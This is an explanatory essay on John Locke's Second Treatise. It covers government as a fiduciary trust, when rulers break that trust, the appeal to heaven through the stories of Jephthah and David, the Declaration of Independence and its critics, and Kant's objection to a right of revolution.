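# Locke's appeal to heaven and the right of revolution as a check on rulers

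## Locke's account of government as a trust

John Locke (1632–1704) was an English philosopher whose *Two Treatises of Government* became one of the founding texts of liberal political thought. In the *Second Treatise*, he argued that free and equal people create governments to protect their lives, liberty and possessions. Rulers hold power on trust, on condition that they use it for the people's good, and they forfeit it if they turn it against the people. If no judge on earth can settle whether rulers have broken this trust, the people may take up arms and leave God to decide who is in the right. Locke called this an appeal to heaven. The people's right to remove such a government and set up another is now known as the right of revolution.

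### The Exclusion Crisis and the quarrel with Filmer

The book came out at the end of 1689, a year after King James II lost the English throne, but Locke had written most of it years earlier. According to *Dating Locke's Second Treatise* (1995), scholars now almost all agree that he wrote both treatises between his return from France in April 1679 and his departure for Holland in August 1683, and made only small additions in 1689. For a long time readers took the book for a defence of the revolution against James, and Locke encouraged this reading in the preface, where he hoped to establish King William's throne and "to make good his title, in the consent of the people".

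England spent the first two of those years in the Exclusion Crisis. King Charles II's heir was his brother James, Duke of York, a convert to Roman Catholicism, and most English people assumed that the Catholic Church meant to destroy their Protestant one. Seaward (2019), in *The Exclusion Parliaments*, describes how three successive parliaments tried to bar James from the succession by law and how Charles dissolved each one. The first met in March 1679, and Charles dissolved it in July after the House of Commons passed an exclusion bill. He held elections for a second parliament but kept it from meeting for more than a year, ignoring a huge petition campaign. When it sat in October 1680, the Commons revived the bill and the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament, rejected it. The third met at Oxford in March 1681 and lasted a week. Charles never called another, and James succeeded him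 in 1685.

Locke was involved in the campaign for exclusion. His patron, the Earl of Shaftesbury, led the campaign and the party that came out of it, the Whigs. According to Liberty Fund's *Chronology of John Locke’s Life*, Locke signed London's "monster petition" of 1680, which demanded that Parliament sit, and assisted Shaftesbury at Oxford the next year. Section 155 of the *Second Treatise*, on an executive that uses force to stop the legislature from meeting, brings those months to mind.

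Scholars still dispute the order of composition. Peter Laslett, whose arguments overturned the old dating, thought Locke began the *Second Treatise* in 1679; Richard Ashcraft placed it after the Oxford parliament. The difference has some bearing on the book's politics, since Locke started while exclusion was still lawfully possible on Laslett's dating, but wrote after Charles had ended that possibility on Ashcraft's. On both datings, he had justified revolution several years before the successful one of November 1688, when William of Orange, the Dutch ruler and James's son-in-law, landed with an army at the invitation of seven peers. Many of James's officers deserted to William, as UK Parliament's *Invasion and desertion* relates, and James fled to France.

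Locke named as his opponent Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist long dead by then, whose *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings* was not printed until 1680. Filmer traced the power of kings to Adam's authority over his family. He could not see how anybody's children "can be free from subjection to their parents", and so denied that people are naturally free. If Filmer was right, a people has no original power to entrust to a ruler and no standing to ask for it back. Locke devoted the *First Treatise* to refuting this argument and opened the *Second* by summarizing his conclusions. He held that Adam had no such authority; that even if he had, his heirs had no right to it; that even if they had, no law settles who the right heir is in every case; and that even if one did, nobody any longer knows which family descends from Adam's eldest line.

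Goldie (2023), in *John Locke and Anglican Royalism*, accepts that Locke was writing against Filmer and not Thomas Hobbes, the more famous theorist of absolute power, but argues that Locke was also targeting royalist opinion more broadly, especially among the Anglican clergy. The preface supports Goldie's argument, because Locke justified attacking a dead man by pointing to preachers who had recently adopted Filmer's doctrine and made it "the current divinity of the times".

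### The basic concepts

Locke began with people who have no common government, a condition he called the state of nature. In section 19 he described it as "living together according to reason, without a common superior on earth". His example is a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America. No court has authority over both, yet each must keep his word, because a law of nature, which anyone can discover by reason, obliges people before any state does. Anyone may also punish those who break that law. But people are poor judges in their own quarrels, and Locke thought this was a main reason for having governments.

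Many commentators think the state of nature exists wherever there is no legitimate authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons instead reads it as a relation between particular people, so one person can be in it towards a second but not towards a third. Section 14 supports Simmons's reading, because Locke counts the rulers of all independent countries as being in a state of nature, even though they live among subjects who have laws and courts.

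A state of war begins when someone uses force without right, which entitles the victim to resist, and it can break out even in a well-policed country. Locke allowed force only where a person cannot appeal to the law, and he illustrated this limit with two thefts in section 207 of the *Second Treatise*. In the first, a man with a sword demands a traveller's purse, which may not have twelve pence in it, and the traveller may lawfully kill him. In the second, a man agrees to hold £100 while the traveller gets off his horse, and then refuses to return it. The second man has done far more damage, but the traveller may not lawfully hurt him, because a court can recover the money. The man with the sword leaves no time to go to court, and no court could restore the traveller's life if he were killed.

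People leave the state of nature when each agrees with all the rest to form one society and let the majority decide for it. The majority then sets up a legislative, Locke's word for the body that makes law. In the England of his day this was King, Lords and Commons acting together, so when Locke called the legislative supreme he was not ranking Parliament above the king. The executive is the power that enforces the laws. It has to operate all the time, but lawmakers don't have to sit all the time. Locke preferred that they go home when their business was finished, because people who both make and enforce the law are tempted to exempt themselves from it. An officer who arrests a thief exercises executive power, and in Locke's scheme the judge who tries the case does too.

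Because no legislature can foresee everything, Locke left the executive a discretion called prerogative, which he described in section 166 as "the power of doing public good without a rule". It covers acts on which the law is silent and sometimes acts against the letter of the law, such as pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. It also covered the English king's choice of when and where parliament met. On Locke's account, Charles II had that choice only for the good of the nation, and a king could abuse it without breaking the law.

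Locke's argument depends on the idea that government is a trust. In section 149 he called the legislative "only a Fiduciary Power to act for certain ends", where "fiduciary" is a legal term for something held on another's behalf. A landowner who puts a steward in charge of an estate keeps the right to dismiss him, and in section 240 Locke asked why it should be otherwise where the welfare of millions is at stake. The founding agreement is among the members of the society, and it gives the ruler, as ruler, no claim. Under a bargain between king and people, by contrast, each side would gain something and could complain if the other defaulted. In section 163 Locke rejected the idea that a prince has an interest separate from the good of the community.

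Some powers cannot form part of any such trust. Locke argued in section 23 that nobody can give away more power than he has, and nobody has the right to destroy himself, so nobody can give a ruler the right to destroy or enslave him. The argument rests on the religious premise that human beings are God's workmanship and property. Simmons finds secular arguments in Locke alongside the religious ones, but the historian John Dunn thinks so much of Locke's case rests on theology that it has only limited relevance to modern politics. Anyone who drops the theology still needs another reason why people cannot give up their own safety.

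### Dissolution of society and dissolution of government

A landowner who dismisses a steward still has the estate, but defenders of obedience doubted that a people could remove its king with so little loss. They feared that without a common judge, only a crowd of individuals would remain, each judging for himself. Locke answered them in *Of the Dissolution of Government*, the last chapter of the *Second Treatise*, which begins in section 211 by distinguishing between "the dissolution of the society and the dissolution of the government".

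Locke thought that each member's agreement with the rest makes a society, and that foreign conquest is almost the only thing that ends one. Conquest scatters the people, and the government then falls too, as a house does when a whirlwind carries off its materials. But rulers can destroy a government from within, by changing the legislative or breaking their trust, without ending the members' agreement with one another. Locke concluded in section 243 that the power individuals gave up on entering society does not return to them while the society lasts. What the rulers forfeit "reverts to the Society", which may set up a new legislative in either the old form or a new form. No one regains the right to be judge in his own quarrels, and each member still owes it to the others to accept the majority's decision.

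Locke's second reply, in sections 90 and 91, was that an absolute prince is already in a state of nature towards his subjects, because no judge stands over both. The subjects can still take one another to court, so they remain in civil society with each other when the prince is removed. Simmons's reading makes good sense of this, since it allows a subject to be in the state of nature towards the king and in civil society with the neighbours. Locke added in section 93 that anyone who supposes people would accept such a prince for the sake of safety must suppose that they are careful about polecats and foxes but content "to be devoured by lions".

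Locke did not keep cleanly to the distinction he drew in section 211. In section 212 he called the legislative the soul that gives the commonwealth its unity, and said that when it breaks, "dissolution and death follows". In section 219 he said that when the executive abandons his post and no one enforces the laws, the people become "a confused multitude, without order or connexion". This sounds very like the crowd the royalists warned of. In 1973 the philosopher John Mabbott based a criticism of Locke on the distinction, and Wittwer's *Locke and the Right of Resistance* offers an interpretation meant to avoid that criticism. Perhaps the kindest reading is that sections 212 and 219 describe the condition people may find themselves in, while section 243 describes what they are entitled to do about it. But then a disordered multitude holds a right that only an organised body can use, and Locke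 has not explained how the multitude becomes such a body.

England had just been through something close to a test of Locke's account. With James gone, no king could summon a parliament, so William summoned Lords and MPs to an assembly called a Convention. They argued for days over whether James had abdicated or had only deserted the throne for a time, as UK Parliament's *The Convention and Bill of Rights* recounts, and in February 1689 they offered the crown jointly to William and his wife Mary. This is weaker evidence that a society can act when its government lapses than it seems, because William had called the assembly himself, had an army in the capital, and cut the debate short by threatening to leave the country unless they made him king. The same revolution became very bloody in Ireland and Scotland.

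How much of a society outlasts its government seems to depend on what the society had to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* takes this view and does not side with either Locke or Hobbes in general. The American colonists had their own legislatures, where they had learned to organise and lead. Russia had little of the kind in the early stages of its revolution, and small groups of mutinous soldiers and striking workers acted on their own while factions fought each other.

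### Resistance, rebellion and revolution

The terms resistance, rebellion and revolution need defining, because Locke used one of them in a way that few people do now. In the usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends, resistance can be as narrow as refusing to pay one tax while obeying every other law. Rebellion rejects a government's authority altogether, whether the rebels want a different government, a separate country or no government at all. Revolution is rebellion that also tries to replace the old government with a new one, by forceful means outside the constitution. Political speech is much looser. The United States government called the secession of the Southern states a rebellion, while many Confederates called it the Second American Revolution.

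Locke defines a rebel as anyone who brings back force against law. He traced the word to the Latin *rebellare*, which he glossed in section 226 as to "bring back again the state of War". He held that rebellion is opposition to authority and that authority lies in the laws, not in the persons who hold office, so a king who overrides the laws by force is a rebel against his own country. Locke thought rulers were the most likely to rebel, because they have force at hand and flatterers around them. People who take up arms against such a king are not rebels in Locke's sense, though they would now be called revolutionaries. Section 226 makes sense only with this definition, because Locke recommends the people's power to replace their government there as "the best fence against Rebellion".

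Locke drew two claims from the idea of government as a trust. The first is that the people have the right to judge for themselves whether their rulers have broken the trust, and to resist by force if they have. The second is that the prospect of such resistance makes rulers less likely to abuse their power. Either claim could be true without the other, since a people with the right to resist might lack the means to deter a ruler, and fear of a mob with no such right might still restrain one.

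## What counts as a breach of trust

In several chapters of the *Second Treatise*, Locke describes acts by which rulers break their trust, sometimes in definitions and sometimes in replies to readers who feared that his doctrine would lead to constant revolts. These acts include much more than cruelty or plunder. A ruler can break the trust without injuring anyone in particular, for example by fixing an election.

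### Tyranny as power beyond right

In section 199 Locke defined tyranny as "the exercise of power beyond right, which no body can have a right to". He contrasted it with usurpation, in which someone exercises a power that belongs to somebody else. Because a tyrant does things that no holder of the office may do, even a lawful king can be a tyrant. He becomes one when he follows his own will instead of the law and governs for his own advantage. Locke supported this with two speeches to Parliament by James I, the grandfather of Charles II, who had said that a king becomes a tyrant as soon as he stops ruling by his laws. Royalists could hardly call this view dangerous when a king had expressed it himself. In section 201 Locke added that a group can also be tyrants, and gave the Thirty who ruled Athens as an example.

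Locke put the legal side of the definition most sharply in section 202: "tyranny begins" when law ends, if the ruler's breach harms somebody. An officer may hold a valid warrant to arrest a man in the street, but if he breaks into the man's house to serve it, the man may resist him as he would a robber. Locke saw no reason why this should hold for constables but not for kings. Mack (2022), in *Resistance against Unjust Force*, regards it as a deep premise of Locke's doctrine that rulers are under the same basic moral constraints as everyone else. If a woman may not lock a man in her shed for competing with her business, the king may not lock him in the Tower of London for competing with the king's friends.

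Locke used two tests, whether the ruler broke the law and whether he was serving the people. Prerogative shows that these can conflict, since a king may break the law for the public good or abuse his trust while obeying it. When they conflict, Locke went by purpose. He wrote in section 161 that if people dispute a prerogative, its tendency to do them good or harm "will easily decide that question". "Easily" is hard to accept, because people can look up a law but have to infer a ruler's purpose from his actions, and much of the difficulty in Locke's standard comes from having to make that inference.

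### Changing the legislative

In the last chapter of the *Second Treatise*, Locke turned from wrongs against individuals to wrongs against the whole society. He argued in section 212 that people need obey only the lawmakers they have appointed, and that if anyone else takes over the lawmaking, they may set up a new legislative. He then imagined a government that matched England's, with a hereditary king, hereditary nobles and an elected assembly, and went through the ways its king might change the legislative.

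A king can replace the laws with his own arbitrary will (section 214). A king who rules by decree has done this even if Parliament still exists, because Locke held that the real legislative is whoever makes the rules people actually have to obey. A king can also keep the assembly from meeting when it is due, or from acting freely when it meets (section 215). Locke thought members needed freedom to debate and enough time to finish their business, and that an assembly without these was a legislative only in name. If the king uses force to stop it from meeting, he is at war with the people, who may restore it by force (section 155).

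In section 216, Locke also counted it as a breach for a king to change the electors or the way elections are held without the people's consent and against their common interest. These two conditions left room for reform, which Locke thought English elections badly needed. In section 157 he complained that a ruined town, with scarcely as much housing as a sheepcote, sent as many members to Parliament as a whole populous county. A king who corrected this would be restoring the old legislative rather than setting up a new one. Locke wrote in section 158 that a change is wrong when it tends to oppress the people and "to set up one part or party" over the rest. A king could therefore use the same legal power to redistribute seats either in keeping with his trust or in breach of it.

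Section 217 covers cases where the king or the legislative hands the people over to a foreign power. People formed a society to live under their own laws, and foreign rule takes that away. Under section 219, a government also ends if the holder of executive power abandons his post and nobody can enforce the laws. Neglect is enough, even without ambition on the ruler's part. The Convention of 1689 debated a similar question when it considered whether James II had abdicated.

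In section 218 Locke puts most of the blame for altering the legislative on the king, because the king has the force, treasure and offices of the state and can treat his opponents as enemies of the government. Nobody else could alter the legislative without an open rebellion. In Locke's view, nobles and members of the assembly share the king's guilt if they help him or fail to do what they can to stop him.

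### Direct breaches of trust

Rulers can also leave the legislative in place and turn it against the people. In section 221 Locke held that legislators break their trust when they "endeavour to invade the property of the subject" or to make themselves masters of the people's lives and liberties. The attempt is a breach even if it fails. Under section 222, legislators also break their trust by putting such absolute power into someone else's hands. Locke named ambition, fear, folly and corruption as possible motives, so legislators can commit a breach without being wicked.

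The king has what Locke called a double trust, because he takes part in making the law and also has the supreme power to enforce it. He breaks this trust if he tries to make his own will the law or if he corrupts the assembly. He might use public money, force and offices to win over the representatives, or use promises and threats to make the electors choose men who have already agreed how they will vote. Locke thought no breach of trust could be greater. People choose representatives to hear and weigh the arguments, and a man who has promised his vote before the debate cannot do that. Taken literally, this reasoning would also condemn many modern politicians, who promise voters a programme and then vote with their party. Locke's case is worse, because the ruler whom the assembly is supposed to check is extracting the promise, and he is using public money to do it.

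Locke concluded that a king who has "once attempted any such thing as this" can no longer be trusted. So for this breach, at least, he did not ask people to wait for a second offence.

### The limits on using force

Locke did not allow people to take up arms while the law could still put the wrong right. In section 207 he confined force to cases "where a man is intercepted from appealing to the law", which is why his traveller could kill the highwayman but not the man who kept the £100. The court also has to work. Mack quotes section 20, where Locke insisted that violence by the officers of justice is still violence, "however coloured with the name, pretenses, or forms of law". Locke did not say how many cases people must lose before they may conclude that the courts have stopped working.

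Sincerity does not excuse people who resist by mistake. Locke writes in section 204 that anyone who uses force against anything other than unjust and unlawful force brings on himself "a just condemnation both from God and man". He adds in section 205 that in countries whose law makes the prince's person sacred, subjects may resist his officers but not the prince himself, unless he has put himself in a state of war with his people. Mack finds this puzzling, because Locke held elsewhere that nobody in civil society is exempt from its laws. Mack guesses that Locke included the paragraph to protect himself against accusations of advocating the killing of kings.

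Suppose a king robs a few people and uses his power to block their way to court. In section 208, Locke said that the victims have a right to fight back but will seldom use it, because they would be "sure to perish" in a contest that the rest of the people do not think concerns them. He thought a few victims could no more overturn a settled state than a madman could. The situation changes under section 209 if the illegal acts reach the majority, or if they fall on only a few but set a precedent that seems to threaten everyone.

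Locke predicted that isolated injustices would not cause a general revolt, but he did not explicitly forbid one. A firmer limit comes from Mack's distinction between the last two chapters of the *Second Treatise*. In "Of Tyranny", Locke mainly defended the right of individuals to protect themselves, and in "Of the Dissolution of Government" he added the rights of political society, which acts by majority. A man whom the king has robbed may take his goods back by force if no court will help him, but he may not set up a new legislative on his own.

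### The long train of abuses and the captain bound for Algiers

An injustice to a few people threatens everyone only if the ruler means to continue, so the people have to judge what he intends. Locke thought they could do this from the pattern of the ruler's acts. In section 225 he wrote that people will put up with great mistakes and "many wrong and inconvenient laws", but not with "a long train of abuses, prevarications and artifices, all tending the same way". The direction of the abuses matters as much as their number, because a government that is only making mistakes should sometimes reduce its own power by them. If every apparent mistake increases the ruler's power, people have good reason to think the acts are deliberate.

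Locke described the evidence more fully in section 210. The people notice that the ruler professes one thing and does another. He promotes ministers who serve his designs and drops those who oppose them. He publicly condemns the religion most likely to introduce arbitrary power but secretly favours it. English readers of the 1680s would have taken this religion to be Catholicism. Locke compared the people to a ship's passenger who can't help concluding that the captain is taking him to Algiers, a port where corsairs sold captured Christians into slavery. Cross winds, leaks and shortages of men and provisions often force the captain to change course, but he steers for Algiers again as soon as he can.

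The detours matter in Locke's example because a ruler who wants absolute power will often have to retreat, and a retreat does not clear him if everyone can see what forced it. But a suspicious enough passenger could explain away every change of course like this, and then nothing the captain did would clear him. The inference is fair only if some behaviour would count in the captain's favour, such as holding another course in fair weather. The political equivalent would be a ruler giving up a power that he could easily have kept. Locke did not discuss false suspicion at length, because he thought a good ruler had little to fear from it. In section 209 he said that a governor who means well can no more hide it from his people than a father can hide his love from his children, but a frightened public may not recognise good intentions so easily.

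Locke relied on intention because he thought people have a right to act before a tyranny is complete, when they can point to little harm already done. The earlier they act, the more they must infer what the ruler intends.

### Three test cases

If a parliament passes one bad law, such as a tariff that ruins a town, Locke expects the people to bear it (section 225). But a single law can be a breach of trust by itself. If it gave the king power to tax and imprison at will, the legislators would be putting absolute power into another's hands, which Locke counts as a breach (section 222).

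One cancelled election is more serious, and whether it breaches trust depends on who had the right to set the date. Locke wrote in section 154 that if the constitution fixes the date, the executive only issues the instructions for holding the election. If the constitution leaves the date to the executive's judgement, as it did in the England of Charles II, people have to ask whether he is using that judgement for their good. A ruler who cancels an election with a fixed date and stays in office has a further problem, because under section 198 nobody owes obedience to a person who holds power in a way the law does not prescribe, even if "the form of the commonwealth be still preserved". And where the people have limited the term of their legislature, its power returns to them under section 243 when the term ends, whatever the ruler intended.

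A ruler who cancels an election has two possible defences. A plague or an invasion might justify a short delay as prerogative, just as a fire justifies pulling down a house to stop it spreading. And if a court can order the election and the ruler will obey, the people may not use force, because force must be a last resort. If neither defence applies, Locke seems to allow force after one cancelled election, without waiting for a "long train of abuses".

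The hardest case is a series of lawful steps. A governing party might lengthen the assembly's term by two years, let ministers appoint the election officials, make it harder for new candidates to stand, and fill the courts with loyal judges as the old ones retire. After ten years, it might pass a law that lets the assembly choose its own successors. Elections would then have ended, even though the party followed the correct procedure every time.

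Locke would not have accepted the procedure as a defence, because he held in section 157 that the people constitute the legislative and that "no inferior power can alter it". An assembly therefore cannot lawfully vote itself into permanent existence. That last step is a breach on its own. The earlier steps are harder to judge because each can be taken honestly. Governments sometimes reform election offices for good reasons, and judges retire. Only the pattern of steps is evidence against the party, and it is hard to see at the start.

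The last-resort condition makes this worse. While elections and courts still work, the people have a remedy and may not use force. By the time that remedy is gone, the party controls everything the people would need to restore it. By Locke's standard, the people can identify this as a breach of trust, but probably not with much confidence until the party's takeover is nearly complete.

### The Declaration of Independence

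Thomas Jefferson reasoned from patterns in this way in *A Summary View of the Rights of British America* (1774), two years before he drafted the American Declaration of Independence. He allowed that single acts of tyranny might come from "the accidental opinion of a day", but thought that a series of oppressions, "pursued unalterably through every change of ministers", proved a plan to enslave the colonies. The point about ministers is a useful addition to Locke, because one minister's bad judgement cannot explain a policy that survives every change of minister.

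The Declaration of Independence, which Congress adopted in July 1776, is close to Locke's wording in its argument. It grants that people are "more disposed to suffer" than to act, a phrase that also appears in section 230 of the *Second Treatise*. It justifies revolution by "a long train of abuses and usurpations, pursuing invariably the same Object". In *Conditions of Revolution*, Klavan (2025) thinks Jefferson chose "abuses and usurpations" to show that George III had met both of Locke's descriptions. The Crown had taken powers that belonged to others by overriding the colonial legislatures, and had claimed powers that nobody should have by suspending trial by jury.

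The list of charges that follows had an English precedent. The National Constitution Center's *The Annotated Declaration of Independence* notes that the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed thirteen grievances against James II. Many of the American charges correspond to Locke's conditions, though not always exactly.

| Locke's condition | Charges against George III |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary will in place of law (214) | Agreeing to suspend colonial legislatures and to let others legislate for the colonies "in all cases whatsoever" |
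| Preventing the assembly from meeting or acting freely (215) | Dissolving assemblies, delaying new elections, and summoning members to distant and uncomfortable places |
| Changing elections (216) | Refusing laws for new districts unless the inhabitants gave up their representation |
| Subjection to a foreign power (217) | Combining with others to impose "a jurisdiction foreign to our constitution" |
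| Abandoning office (219) | Declaring the colonists out of his protection |
| Invading property (221–222) | Approving taxes without the colonists' consent |
| No remedy left (207) | Making judges dependent on his will, and answering petitions with further injuries |

Two critics published replies in 1776. One, the English barrister John Lind, complained in *An Answer to the Declaration of the American Congress* that Congress was "endeavouring to supply by numbers, what they wanted in weight". He also argued that the king had nothing to gain, since a stronger Parliament would give him neither new powers nor more revenue. This defence does not answer Locke, who had said that legislators can break their trust too. Jefferson had made the same point in 1774, when he wrote that the colonists would be slaves to 160,000 tyrants, meaning the voters of Britain. Lind's reply to the opening charges was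 stronger. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *That Audacious Paper* (2025), he replied that the first three concerned ordinary powers of the Crown, which earlier kings had used routinely.

Thomas Hutchinson, a former governor of Massachusetts, answered the charges in more detail in *Strictures Upon the Declaration* (1776). He explained that the meeting place the Declaration called distant and uncomfortable was Cambridge, four miles from Boston, where the assembly had often sat at its own request. He said the long wait for a new assembly had lasted less than three months before the towns organised a convention. He also argued that the burning of towns and the use of foreign mercenaries were acts to suppress a rebellion, so they could not have caused it. He challenged the Americans to name one act in which the king had exceeded his lawful powers.

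Klavan answers this kind of criticism by saying that the offences were cumulative, so showing that each was fairly normal misses the point. He is right about what Locke's standard requires. But a series of acts proves a design only if the acts are unlikely without one, and a royal veto of the sort every recent king had used is weak evidence of a new plot. The case rests mostly on the later charges, about taxes, charters and suspended legislatures. *Jefferson's Charges Against the King, Group I* points out that almost everything Hutchinson dismissed as trivial or misrepresented came from the first group of charges, and that the later ones concerned much better-known disputes. It also notes that when Jefferson first accused the king of rejecting good laws, in 1774, his only example was the veto of colonial duties on imported slaves.

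Hutchinson also used the argument from patterns against the colonists. He was sure that a few men in the main colonies had wanted independence before Parliament taxed anyone, that they used every new incident to stir up the public, and that each concession "only produced further demand". In his version, the colonists were pursuing a fixed goal, and their professions of loyalty did not change it. He and Jefferson considered much the same events, but each found a consistent direction in the other side's acts and treated his own side's acts as responses to it.

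Hutchinson and Jefferson also disagreed about whether Parliament was the colonists' own government. Hutchinson held that the colonists had never been a separate people and that Parliament was their supreme legislature, so its taxes were acts of their own government. Parliament was, to Jefferson, a body of outsiders with no authority over the colonists. Locke's list does little to settle this, because almost every item assumes that people already agree on what their society is and who makes its laws.

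### Where the threshold is vague

Locke's descriptions of when revolution becomes justified do not match. In section 149 he wrote that rulers forfeit their trust when they "manifestly" neglect or oppose its purpose, which concerns what the rulers have done. In section 168 he wrote that the right of revolution does not operate until "the majority feel it, and are weary of it", which concerns what the people feel. In section 230 he described the people as "universally" persuaded by clear evidence. Under these descriptions, a careful ruler might betray the people for years without the majority noticing, and the majority might also feel betrayed when a ruler has done nothing wrong.

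Perhaps the most sensible reading is that the ruler's conduct creates the right to resist, and the people's feelings only determine whether anyone will use it. This fits section 208, where a few victims have the right but will not fight, and section 168, where Locke gave even "any single man" the liberty to appeal to heaven. On this reading, his reassuring remarks about the people's patience do not establish how bad a government must be before they may replace it. Locke was clear that ordinary bad laws do not justify revolution and that corrupting elections does, but he left the cases in between to whoever has the right to judge them.

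The vagueness matters most for minorities. If a king persecutes a small religious group and everyone else feels sure he will stop there, neither condition in section 209 is met. Locke would still allow the group to defend itself once the courts had failed it, but by his own account it would almost certainly lose.

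## The appeal to heaven and who may judge

Who should judge whether a king has broken his trust when he and his people disagree and no court has authority over both? Royalists thought this problem ruled out any right of resistance. Locke called it "the old Question" in section 168 and "the common Question" in section 240. He answered that the people judge for themselves whether to fight, while God judges who is in the right.

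### Jephthah and the Ammonites

Locke first used the phrase "appeal to heaven" in section 20, about people whom corrupt judges have denied justice. In section 21 he explained it with a story from the Book of Judges. Jephthah, a prostitute's son who had become a bandit, took command of the Israelites when the king of the Ammonites was about to invade. *Appealing to Heaven* (Moyn, 2009) recounts the messages the two sides exchanged before the battle. The Ammonite king demanded the return of land he said Israel had taken. Jephthah replied that Israel had won it from another king, who had attacked them, and that God had meant them to have it. He also asked why the Ammonites were complaining now, when Israel had lived there for three hundred years. He ended by asking that "the Lord the Judge be judge this day" between the two peoples (Judges 11:27). The Ammonites ignored him, and Jephthah fought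 them and won.

In the story of Jephthah, Locke cared that the Israelites and the Ammonites had no court to go to. He thought that if they had had one, "they had never come to a State of War". He ignored the vow for which most readers remember Jephthah, to sacrifice the first creature he saw on coming home victorious, which turned out to be his daughter. According to Moyn, Locke mentioned Jephthah more often in the *Second Treatise* than Abraham, Moses or David.

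It is unclear what Jephthah was asking God to do. He may have meant that whoever won the battle was right, but Moyn observes that he would then have had little reason to argue about the history of the land first. Moyn thinks Locke took Jephthah to be sincerely convinced of his cause while leaving God to judge whether he was right. In *Let the Lord the Judge be judge*, Bradley reads Locke more bleakly, as holding that people at war have no natural or rational norms for settling their claims. He contrasts Locke with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had used the same story to show that people can discover just reasons for war by the light of nature.

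Moyn's reading fits Locke better. In section 241 Locke wrote of God that "He alone, 'tis true, is Judge of the Right", so there must be a right for God to judge. The highwayman of section 207 is in the wrong whether or not a court is within reach. Locke never suggested that Israel and Ammon, who had no common judge, also lacked a common law.

Only God can say for certain who is right, but people have to decide for themselves whether to fight. Locke wrote in section 241 that "every Man is Judge for himself" of whether someone has put himself in a state of war with him, and of whether to appeal to the supreme judge as Jephthah did. In section 21 he left this decision to each person's conscience and added that each will answer for it on the day of judgement. So a person can have the right to make the decision and still get it wrong, as a jury can.

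In Locke's account, victory does not show who was right. In section 176 he considered a people conquered in an unjust war, with no court that could restore what they had lost. He allowed them and their children to appeal to heaven repeatedly until they recovered it, so he cannot have thought that the conqueror's first victory proved anything. An appeal to heaven therefore differs from medieval trial by combat, in which the winner of the fight won the case, because the case stays open until it is judged in the next world.

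Locke meant the prospect of God's judgment to make people careful about appealing to heaven. He warned in section 176 that they must be sure their cause is just and worth the trouble, because they will answer to a tribunal that nobody can deceive. A reader who does not believe in that tribunal can still accept that people must judge for themselves when there is no court. But the warning will restrain that reader much less, and Locke offered little else to restrain someone who is certain but mistaken.

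### David and Saul

Jephthah was dealing with a foreign king, but David asked God to judge between himself and his own king, Saul. Saul was hunting David with an army when he went alone into the cave where David was hiding. David cut off a piece of the king's robe and let him leave, then called after him that the Lord should judge between them, but "mine hand shall not be upon thee" (1 Samuel 24:12). Tarcov (1981), in *Locke's Second Treatise and “The Best Fence Against Rebellion”*, points out that David made the same appeal as Jephthah but meant that a subject should not take up arms against his ruler.

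David's use of the words was closer to what Christians had traditionally taught. Tarcov cites Martin Seliger, who noted that the older view allowed subjects to appeal to heaven only by praying. Locke could oppose this view because he extended Jephthah's kind of appeal, an appeal to arms, from quarrels between nations to quarrels between peoples and their governments. By July 1775 the military meaning was familiar enough for American troops to put the motto "Appeal to Heaven" on a flag. In an account that Moyn quotes, General Putnam's soldiers gave three cheers and fired a cannon as they raised it.

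A royalist could fairly complain that Locke had picked the more convenient story. An oppressed English subject in 1681 was in David's position, not Jephthah's, since he and his persecutor belonged to the same kingdom. Locke would reply that a ruler who uses force without right enters a state of war with his subjects, and is then no more their superior than the king of Ammon was Jephthah's. But Saul also used force without right against David, who still refused to strike him.

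David's reason for waiting was that Saul was the Lord's anointed. Jephthah got his command from the elders of Gilead in return for fighting the Ammonites. Bradley notes that Locke used this fact against Filmer in the *First Treatise*, and that the republican Algernon Sidney used it to show that a ruler's authority comes from a contract with the people. David was right to wait if God appoints kings, because then only God may remove them, but his reason does not apply if the people appoint them. Locke could not settle who appoints kings by choosing between Bible stories, and in section 240 he argued from the way people manage their private affairs.

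### The trustee argument

Section 240 contains Locke's shortest defence of the people's right to judge. It has four premises:

1. Anyone who appoints a trustee or deputy may judge whether he is acting according to the trust.
2. Anyone who has appointed him "must, by having deputed him have still a Power to discard him" if he fails in it.
3. The people appointed the prince and the legislative as their trustees.
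4. What is reasonable between private people is at least as reasonable where the welfare of millions is concerned and the harm is harder to put right.

Locke concluded that "The People shall be Judge", and that they may discard rulers who fail them.

The first two premises are true of a deputy such as the landowner's steward, who can lose his post without any proof of wrongdoing. A trustee in English law is more secure, since someone who hands property over to him usually cannot take it back just because he is dissatisfied. If the trustee misuses the property, the beneficiaries ask a court to remove him. Locke's people are in a stronger position than most beneficiaries because they also set up the trust, but they have no court to ask. The comparison with private trusts therefore shows that rulers must answer for how they use their power and that the people have standing to complain, but not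 that the people may remove them by force.

Locke bases the use of force on his account of the state of war. A steward who has lost his position and barricades himself in the house has no more right to be there than a burglar, and the owner can send for the sheriff. A ruler who has forfeited his power and keeps it with soldiers is in the same position, except that the people have no sheriff. In section 240 Locke says who may decide that the ruler has forfeited his power, and in section 155, on opposing force to force used without authority, he says what the people may do if the ruler won't go.

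The third premise was the one royalists rejected outright. Charles II had inherited his crown, and nobody alive in 1681 had appointed him. Locke traced the people's trust to an agreement by which they had first set up a government. If no such agreement took place, his defenders can still argue that political power exists for the good of the people under it, and that those whose good is at stake are entitled to judge how rulers use it. This argument is weaker than Locke's, because parents hold power for the good of their children, yet small children are not entitled to dismiss them. Locke would answer that adults, unlike small children, can reason about their own good. That reply is sensible, but it rests the right to judge on the people's competence instead of on their having appointed their rulers.

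### Kant's objection

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant denied that there is ever a right of revolution, even against a tyrant who has broken the original contract. He argued that if the people could judge how the head of state runs the constitution, and they disagreed with him, somebody would have to decide which side was right. "Neither can act as judge of his own cause", so they would need a third party with power over the head of state. But whoever had that power would be the true head of state, and the people might disagree with him too. Kant thought the idea contradicted itself, and he left the decision with whoever controls the enforcement of public law.

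He did not think desperate need changed anything. Subjects may say their suffering forced them to rebel, but the ruler can just as readily say their disobedience forced him to be harsh, and then someone must judge between these two excuses as well.

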